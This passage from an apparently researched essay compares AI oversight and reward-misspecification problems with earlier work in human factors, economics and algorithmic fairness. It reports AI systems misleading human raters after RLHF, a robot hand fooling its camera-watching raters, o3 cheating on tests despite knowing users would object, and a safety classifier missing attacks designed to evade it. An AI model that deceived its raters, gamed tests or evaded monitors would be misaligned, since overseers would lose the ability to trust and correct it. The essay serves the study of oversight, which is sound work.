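But this was an observational study of two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each search took. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the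 tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong term for what happened. In considering whether time alone could explain the result, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. That also makes it less likely that they lost skill because of the AI. The researchers favour the explanation that people who come to rely on a system become less motivated and focused without it. This would resemble the lapses in the flight simulator more than the case of Bainbridge's operator who can no longer control the plant, and practising by hand might not be the right remedy.

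Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a different AI system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced doctors did so more often while they had the AI, but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards.

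The Norwegian study is larger and collected its data prospectively, but it wasn't randomized either, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. It also measured something slightly different, because its doctors had no AI for the whole last phase, whereas the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it. The Norwegian doctors may therefore have had more reason to readjust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, and noted that trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients could also explain its result. So at least in medicine, Bainbridge's claims about monitoring have much better support than her claim about lost skill.

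### Cockpits and Article 14

Aviation adopted several measures of the kind Bainbridge recommended. Airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators throughout their careers, and crews make one pilot explicitly responsible for monitoring while the other flies. Regulators took longer to address practice in flying by hand. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. All 228 people on board died. In 2013, thirty years after Bainbridge made essentially the same suggestion, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft.

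Flying became much safer over those decades, but engines, navigation and air traffic control also improved, so it is hard to say how much human factors research contributed. Aviation has advantages that many users of AI lack. Pilots are licensed professionals, investigators study serious accidents in detail, and instruments usually provide a separate source of information about what the aircraft is doing.

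Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

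A second experiment in the NASA report bears on both requirements. Skitka had 48 students fly the simulator alone and 48 pairs fly it together. Some students learned about automation bias, some were told that they must verify the aid's instructions, and some were told only that they could. The group that learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the group told only that they could verify. This result gives some support to making overseers aware of automation bias, but the training did not reduce errors of omission. Neither telling people that they must verify nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a significant difference.

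Adding a second crew member made no significant difference either. This result gives reason to doubt that two reviewers are twice as good as one, but it doesn't show that the EU's rule will fail. The students in each pair shared a display, and the co-pilot also had to do multiplication problems. The AI Act requires each person to verify the match separately, which could prevent one from relying on the other.

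In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, he thought, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, since officials can point to the person in charge of correcting them. That person may then take the blame for decisions made by those who bought the system. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

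Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence without giving up on individual overseers. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, argued in 2023 that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, with further checks on them. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that oversight can be effective if the person has the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and suitable intentions. These conditions are sensible, but the flight simulator study is a difficult case for them, because the students could see accurate instruments and could ignore the aid, and many still followed it. Even someone who rejects Green's broader pessimism would therefore find it hard to dismiss his demand for evidence from the actual arrangement.

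Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. But an overseer who rarely catches errors may reassure the public just as well as one who often does, which is close to what worried Green.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that write software have made this kind of oversight an everyday task. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before potentially risky actions, so the user may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day.

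Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though this may only mean that they wanted something else. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the requests altogether by starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

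A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving the request could do no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command.

About 17 percent of testers rejected the dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent did when it came after 50 or more other requests. This resembles the decline Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth. Testers may also have cared less than they would have about their own files, because the project wasn't theirs and the environment was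 built for the study.

An automated classifier, which separately checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It missed only six that the testers caught, so combining the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, hardly more than the classifier alone. If each person catches 13.6 percent, matching the classifier would take about 15 reviewers per command, since 1 − 0.864¹⁵ is about 89 percent. Even that assumes the reviewers' errors are independent, which the experiment with pairs gives some reason to doubt.

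Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. Its data from real use also favor the classifier, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier.

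The new arrangement repeats a pattern that Bainbridge described. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The user therefore keeps some of the hardest decisions while getting less practice on routine ones. Someone also has to check the classifier. In tests by the safety organization Apollo Research, it still missed 7 percent of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic strengthened it.

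### When a careful supervisor still cannot tell

A more alert tester would probably have caught the planted commands, because they were clearly dangerous. Scalable oversight, which *Concrete Problems* named in 2016, also covers work that a supervisor can't judge reliably with the resources available. Bainbridge's impossible task comes closest to this, because her operator could be alert and well trained and still unable to check the computer.

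Her operator's problem is narrower than that of someone overseeing a language model, though. The computer follows fully specified rules, and the operator can't keep up because it applies them so quickly and to so many variables. An engineer with the plant's records and a week to study them could in principle check its decisions afterwards. Someone rating a language model's answer to a research question may have no rules to check it against, and an expert could need months to find out whether it is right.

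The two fields also assume different things about the machine. A plant controller may hide a clogged pipe by compensating for it, but nobody built or adjusted the controller to satisfy the operator watching it. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which strengthens whatever earns a high rating, including mistakes that raters don't notice. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the judgments of people who watched it on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Neither the hand nor Ofria's digital organisms, which passed his test by not replicating, needed any intention to deceive.

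Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect on human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but not better at the tasks. People who had only a few minutes for each answer accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming problems. In the flight simulator, by contrast, experimenters had planted the wrong instructions, and no process had selected them for being convincing.

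Because the causes differ, some remedies for one problem do little for the other. Breaks and simulator practice may help a tired supervisor, but they won't reveal a flaw the supervisor lacks the knowledge to see. One proposed remedy for that lack of knowledge is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), people judged answers to questions about a story that only the debating models could read. The judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. But debate requires a judge who pays attention, so it would do little for a programmer who approves the fiftieth request without reading it.

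Other lessons from human factors research apply well to AI. Like the flight simulator experiments, the Claude Code test used planted errors to measure whether a review process works, and anyone proposing a new form of oversight could do the same. Automation bias also matters when the work is hard to judge, since a supervisor who has seen many good answers from a model has even less reason to question the next one.

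Bainbridge and the AI safety community were thus working on overlapping problems. She stated the problem of human oversight in general terms, as her paper's central message, 33 years before *Concrete Problems*, so she clearly reached it independently. Her paper is an anticipation of scalable oversight in Merton's sense, because she saw that people cannot reliably check a machine that outperforms them but did not consider a machine optimized for their approval. That omission affects one of her remedies. She advised that computers should make decisions in a way that operators can follow, which helps if the explanation reflects how the computer decided. But a system trained on people's ratings of its explanations may learn to give explanations that are easy to follow and wrong.

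## Did economics and management find the flaw in measured targets first?

A person's rating of an explanation is a proxy for how good the explanation is, and managers and economists would recognize how it fails. They had long seen employees, schools and banks improve their measured results without improving what people cared about.

The best-known name for the problem, Goodhart's law, comes from a monetary economist, but students of public administration recognized the problem much earlier. In 1938 Clarence Ridley, who directed the city managers' association, and his assistant Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, reviewed ways of evaluating police forces, libraries and other city services. The Economic Policy Institute's *Holding Accountability to Account* recounts that they concluded quantitative measures were mostly inappropriate, because most services have several purposes and weighing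 them requires difficult judgments.

### From employment offices to central banks

V. F. Ridgway made the argument about organizations in general in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956). According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, one of Ridgway's cases was a public employment office that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. Interviewers could score well by hurrying people through, even if they found few of them jobs. Ridgway also found cases where two obvious fixes, using several measures at once and combining them into a single score, had each done harm.

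According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway thought employees tend to read a measure as a definition of what matters in their job, even when managers introduced it only for information. He called measures useful tools but warned that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease" (quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"*).

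Management scholar Steven Kerr broadened the criticism of measured targets in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that a gap between what an organization rewards and what it says it wants can be sensible, because organizations often have to serve contradictory goals.

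Donald Campbell, a social psychologist who studied how to evaluate government programmes, published his law in 1976 and again in 1979. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. If a school's funding depends on test scores, the scores may come to mean less and the teaching may get worse. Washington State University's *Campbell's Law and performance evaluations* (2015) quotes a wording from Campbell that extends the law to some qualitative indicators too.

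Charles Goodhart reached his law through British monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes the experience of running the approach that the British authorities adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were trying to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Each targeted the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the measures that had become targets.

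Suppose bank deposits and spending have grown together for years, and the central bank decides to limit deposits. Banks and their customers can arrange much the same lending in a form that the official measure doesn't count. Deposit growth then slows, but spending and inflation may continue as before.

At a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

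In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas objected to how economists used past data to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so the relationships in the data may change when the policy does. For example, high inflation had tended to accompany low unemployment. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and employers might come to expect it and build it into wages, which would leave unemployment roughly where it was.

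### Was the mid-1970s a true multiple?

Jeff Rodamar's *Campbell versus Goodhart* (2018) concludes that Campbell came first. According to a personal research note, *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently*, Campbell presented versions of his law at conferences in May and October 1974, while Goodhart's papers came from the July 1975 conference. Campbell's earliest formulations may go back to 1969. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) cites Rodamar for the claim that the two men noted the problem independently. That seems likely, since Campbell was a psychologist and Goodhart a monetary economist, and nobody appears to have found evidence that Goodhart knew of Campbell's talks. But either man could still have drawn on Ridgway's paper, which had been in print since 1956.

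According to the research note, decades of government by numerical targets had made the insight almost inevitable by the mid-1970s. The weakness of this explanation, also given in the note, is that one can say in hindsight that conditions were ripe for any simultaneous discovery. If the insight depended on the failures of the 1960s and 1970s, it is also hard to see how Ridgway published it in 1956, or Ridley and Simon much of it in 1938. The mid-1970s may simply be when the idea got names that people remembered.

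It is less clear that Campbell and Goodhart found the same thing. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence describes Campbell's schools at least as well as Goodhart's banks, so anyone who starts from it will find the two laws nearly identical. Kuhn objected to treating the conservation of energy as one discovery for the same reason, that a later formulation made different findings look alike.

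The two laws differ slightly in their remedies. An education authority could send inspectors into schools or write new test questions every year. Neither approach would have helped a central bank much, because banks that move their lending elsewhere aren't falsifying anything. Lucas's remedy, modeling how people will respond to the new policy, would help in both cases. Goodhart later wrote that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat more general, because authorities that have set a target may overlook manipulation in order to claim success. He wrote this decades after stating the law in a passing remark, so he may have read more into it than he originally meant.

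Campbell and Goodhart probably made the same discovery independently, if the discovery is that using a number for control makes it less informative, though their explanations differ. Lucas was mainly concerned with forecasting, which doesn't require anyone to have set a target.

### Paying for the part that shows

None of these authors gave a precise account of how strongly to reward an imperfect measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) did so in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, while trying to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed wage when economic theory implied that employers should tie pay to results. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one affects how people divide their attention among them. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking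 and clear writing, which the tests did not cover.

In a simple version of the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into tested skills and t₂ into untested ones. Her pay is

w = αx + β, where x = t₁ + ε

Here x is the test result, ε is random error, α is the bonus for each point and β is her fixed salary. She chooses the efforts t₁ and t₂ that maximize her pay minus her personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school can't pay for t₂ because it can't measure it.

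To take a numerical case, suppose that her cost is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂)

The last term is the satisfaction she gets from teaching, and the term ½t₁t₂ makes each kind of effort more tiring the more of the other she does. She increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost her as much as it pays, so that

t₁ + ½t₂ = 6 + α

½t₁ + t₂ = 6

Without a bonus, she puts 4 units into each. With a bonus of 3, she puts 8 units into tested skills and 2 into untested ones. Suppose a unit of tested teaching is worth 2 to the school and a unit of untested teaching is worth 4. Her work is then worth 2 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 24 without the bonus and 2 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 24 with it. The pupils are no better off overall and the teacher's personal cost has gone up by 6, but a school that looked only at test results would think the bonus a great success, because the average result has doubled.

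Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best bonus. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, it reduces to

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂, here 2 and 4, are the values of another unit of tested and untested teaching. C₁₂, here ½, is how much a unit of one kind of effort raises the cost of adding to the other. C₂₂, here 1, is how much a unit of untested effort raises the cost of the next. The best bonus is therefore 2 − 4 × ½ = 0. If untested teaching were worth only 2, the best bonus would be 1, half of what the school should pay if the two kinds of effort did not compete. If it were worth 6, the best bonus would be −1, meaning the school should penalize high scores. When the teacher dislikes risk, random error in the tests shrinks any bonus further.

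In a more extreme case, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. Because the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed draws all the effort away from care, and a fixed price is best. This result holds only if the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, so Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit.

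Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed keeping the bonus but dividing the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. As evidence for their model, they cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. They didn't design these studies to test the model, and other explanations are possible. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. Her cheating is closer to Campbell's corruption of an indicator than to a shift of attention. They note briefly that one can treat such manipulation in much the same way, by weakening the incentive until the loss from manipulation balances the gain from real work.

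### A reward as an incomplete contract

Economists and legal scholars have argued for decades that a contract usually can't specify everything that matters, so the problem is hard to escape by writing everything down. That would require what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation. The parties can't think of every situation, drafting costs money, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't verify.

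*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract looks complete, but neither party meant it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Like people drafting a contract, designers can't imagine every situation, and careful design is expensive. Some goals can't be taught to a machine by any known method, much as some contract terms can't be verified by a court. Designers may also plan to revise a reward once they know more, as some contracting parties plan to renegotiate. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and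 that designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating each failure as an accident.

They also apply the multitask model to AI. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task, but it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way. For a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward and courtesy to other drivers is hard, so it may be best to reward speed less than one could.

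This advice applies only partly to AI systems. A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, because she wanted to teach before anyone offered her a bonus. A system that learns only from its reward, like Sims's creatures, has no earlier habits and would learn nothing without a reward. A language model already trained on a large body of human writing is more like the teacher, since training it less intensively on a proxy leaves more of its earlier habits in place.

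Courts and customs also add unwritten terms to a human employee's contract, and both sides know roughly what those terms are, but nothing adds them to a robot's reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from *Concrete Problems*, in which a robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room and knocks over a vase that wasn't there during training. A person paid per box, under a contract that didn't mention vases, would walk around the vase. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad.

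Adding a penalty for disturbing things would not solve the problem either. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, the robot should probably break the vase, unless the vase is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need machines able to consult human norms outside their reward functions.

Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, so a current model would very likely know that people don't want the vase broken. But METR's tests of o3, in which the model said every time that users would not want it to cheat, suggest that a model can know a norm without following it. Fines, reputation and guilt push the person carrying boxes to follow the norms they know. A developer can penalize a model in training, but that changes the model itself, whereas a fine gives an existing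 person a reason to behave differently. The analogy with contracts is weakest at this point, where economics also has the fewest ready-made remedies to offer.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Economists had defined Goodhart's law rather loosely, and safety researchers tried to make it more exact. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. Scott Garrabrant, who proposed the four categories, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

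In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. If the goal and the error both average zero and vary equally, a candidate who scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. In the extremal case, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, treats the extremal case as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

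In the causal case, acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. In the adversarial case, other people with their own aims exploit the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a supposed episode in colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

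The division is useful because the cases need different remedies. Discounting high scores can correct for regressional error, but it won't stop people from breeding snakes for a bounty. The division also helps interpret Goodhart's own evidence. Central banks had picked the measures of money that looked most stable, and some of that stability was probably luck, so it would have declined more than the stability of other measures even if nobody had reacted to the targets. But a loss of luck could not make a chosen measure less reliable than the ones nobody chose. That would require something like banks changing their behaviour.

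El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether pushing a proxy further is merely useless or harmful depends on how often very large errors occur. If such errors are not rare enough, the highest-scoring candidate in a long search probably scored highest because of an error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the error and the goal are not independent.

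### Known early and then borrowed

AI safety papers openly credit earlier work for the idea. *Concrete Problems* mentions Goodhart's law when discussing reward hacking and credits economics. Manheim and Garrabrant begin with Goodhart's wording and add that Campbell arguably came first, *Embedded Agency* quotes Goodhart's 1975 remark, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) also traces the principle to economics. Some of these researchers may have thought of the problem themselves and found Goodhart's name for it afterwards, since a citation doesn't show when someone had an idea. But there is very little evidence that AI safety discovered proxy failure independently. There is strong evidence that Ridgway, Campbell and the economists did not get the idea from AI safety, because they all wrote before there was a safety literature to influence them.

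These writers also recognized that the problem was general, and each expected it to appear in organizations or economies they had not studied. Campbell's law and the cobra story are very close to specification gaming, while Lucas's forecasting problem is less similar.

Under Patinkin's test, Goodhart would get no credit for the discovery, although the safety literature uses his name most. Ridgway and Kerr put the problem in their titles, Lucas devoted his paper to it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom built a theory around it. Goodhart mentioned it as a joke in a paper about British monetary policy, but later readers were still able to develop the idea from there.

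These economists and management scholars did not ask how the problem changes as the agent becomes more capable. The teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model have fixed abilities, and the harm is a worse education or a wasted bonus. Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, say that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes them especially critical for AI. *Extinction Risks from AI* discusses an "Extinction-level" version of Goodhart's law. The safety community added this extension to a general law it had taken from people worried about schools, wages and the money supply.

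## What did critics of fairness and recommender systems find out about proxies?

Researchers who study whether algorithms treat groups of people fairly found measures that were wrong from the start, unlike those in Campbell's schools and Goodhart's banks, which went wrong after people began to respond to them.

Most of the algorithms the critics examined learn from past cases, each with a label that records an outcome, and then predict the label for new cases. But developers often want to predict something that nobody has recorded. An employer who wants good sales staff may know only who sold the most, so sales figures become the label. The model can then predict sales figures accurately and still pick the wrong people. More data and better algorithms don't help, because they only improve the model's predictions of the wrong quantity.

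Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this proxy label problem either. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that developers are likely to test a model on cases labeled the same way as the training cases. The test score then measures how well the model predicts the label, and its mistakes about the true outcome stay hidden.

### Health costs and health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States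 each year.

Outside researchers can rarely see what a company trained its algorithm to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with the medical records of patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile, and it asked the primary care doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

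The algorithm didn't use race. It took a year of insurance claims and predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most. To check it for bias, let R be the risk score and Y an outcome in the year that the score was meant to predict. The scores mean the same thing for both groups if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

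so that patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race. When Y was cost, this was nearly true. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. When Y was health, it was far from true. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

Counts of illnesses depend on diagnosis, so they can miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory tests and blood pressure. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

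The scores could predict cost accurately but misjudge health because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose that care costs $2,000 per illness in one group and $1,500 in another. An accurate prediction of $6,000 then describes a patient with three illnesses in the first group and one with four in the second. All the patients in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and child care, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system.

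To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those put forward automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real algorithm would probably achieve less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which an algorithm must predict. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

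| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and ill ones, so a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

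Doctors had the final say over many of the places and did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. In a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, the figure was 18.3 percent. Choosing those with the worst predicted health instead would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, and in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still planning to put a better label into use.

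The original label was an understandable choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. By that measure the algorithm looked accurate, and the result could have come about without anyone intending it.

### Arrests and where police look

When an algorithm's predictions guide police patrols, they can make its own label worse, because police tend to record more crime where they patrol. The hospital's predictions didn't affect which illnesses there were to count.

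Developers often use arrests as a proxy for crime. Arrest records leave out crimes that the police never discover and include people who did nothing wrong. PredPol is a commercial program that predicts where crime will happen. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that it reinforced inequities by marking mostly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. Police then make more arrests in those neighbourhoods, and the new arrests become training data.

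In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) built a mathematical model of this process and proved why it can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. As a much simpler example, suppose two districts have equal crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 crimes in district A and 10 in district B. Each day the program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one crime wherever it goes. After 30 days, police have recorded 41 crimes in A and still only 10 in B.

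Suppose that residents of each district also report one crime a day. After 30 days the records contain 71 crimes in A and 40 in B. The difference is proportionally smaller, but the patrol has still never visited B. In Ensign and colleagues' model, reported incidents likewise weakened the loop but couldn't remove it. They showed how to change the data fed into a predictive policing system so that it could learn the true crime rate without any change to the system itself. In the example, leaving out the crimes that the patrol found would give 41 and 40, which is nearly right, but only because people in both districts are equally likely to report crime.

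Some critics would object even to a model that predicted the true crime rate. Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that a more accurate model would leave many ethical concerns about criminal justice unresolved and could mask them. A better label helps only if people agree on what the police should do with the predictions.

### How people end up with the wrong target

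Two of the hospital researchers had described the general problem before they published the example. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so an algorithm that learns from them can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. For instance, a stroke appears in the data only if the patient reaches a doctor who recognizes it.

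Passi and Barocas studied how a company chooses one target over another. One of them worked for six months in 2017 on the data science team of an American company they call DataVector. Its subsidiary CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these leads to dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

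The staff disagreed about what quality meant, but they settled on defining it as whether a particular dealer could finance the person. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so there was too little data to predict that. The company had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and its analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the data scientists tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500. In what Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies, a score above 500 stood for a dealer's approval, which stood for whether the person could get finance, which stood for quality.

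The project failed anyway. Many of the scores came as ranges, such as 476 to 525, that straddled the threshold, and the models were barely better than chance at sorting the people in that range, so the company halted the work. Each substitution was a sensible response to missing data, but Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely had ethical questions explicitly in mind when they made such choices. Their evidence comes from one company, though they saw similar behaviour in its other projects.

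Sometimes the choice of target replaces a policy that officials would otherwise have had to write down. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) distinguishes software that applies an existing rule, as in some welfare systems, from software that develops the rule itself, as when a company uses machine learning to screen job applications. Critics can read the welfare system's rule and object to it, but before they can object to the screening system, they have to find out what its developers trained it to predict.

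In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach offered a way to check a target before anyone relies on it. Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call the thing itself a construct and the measurable stand-in its operationalization, and they have standard tests for whether the two match. Jacobs and Wallach wrote that computer science largely lacked this practice, so its researchers tended to treat the stand-in as the thing itself.

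One test is whether repeated measurements agree. A model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test results gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Another test is whether the measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. Health cost fails this test because it reflects access to care as well as illness. Researchers can also check whether a measure predicts related things that were not used to calculate it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared risk scores with patients' health.

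A measure should also agree with other measures of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this test can mislead. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, and that agreement would hide the flaw they share.

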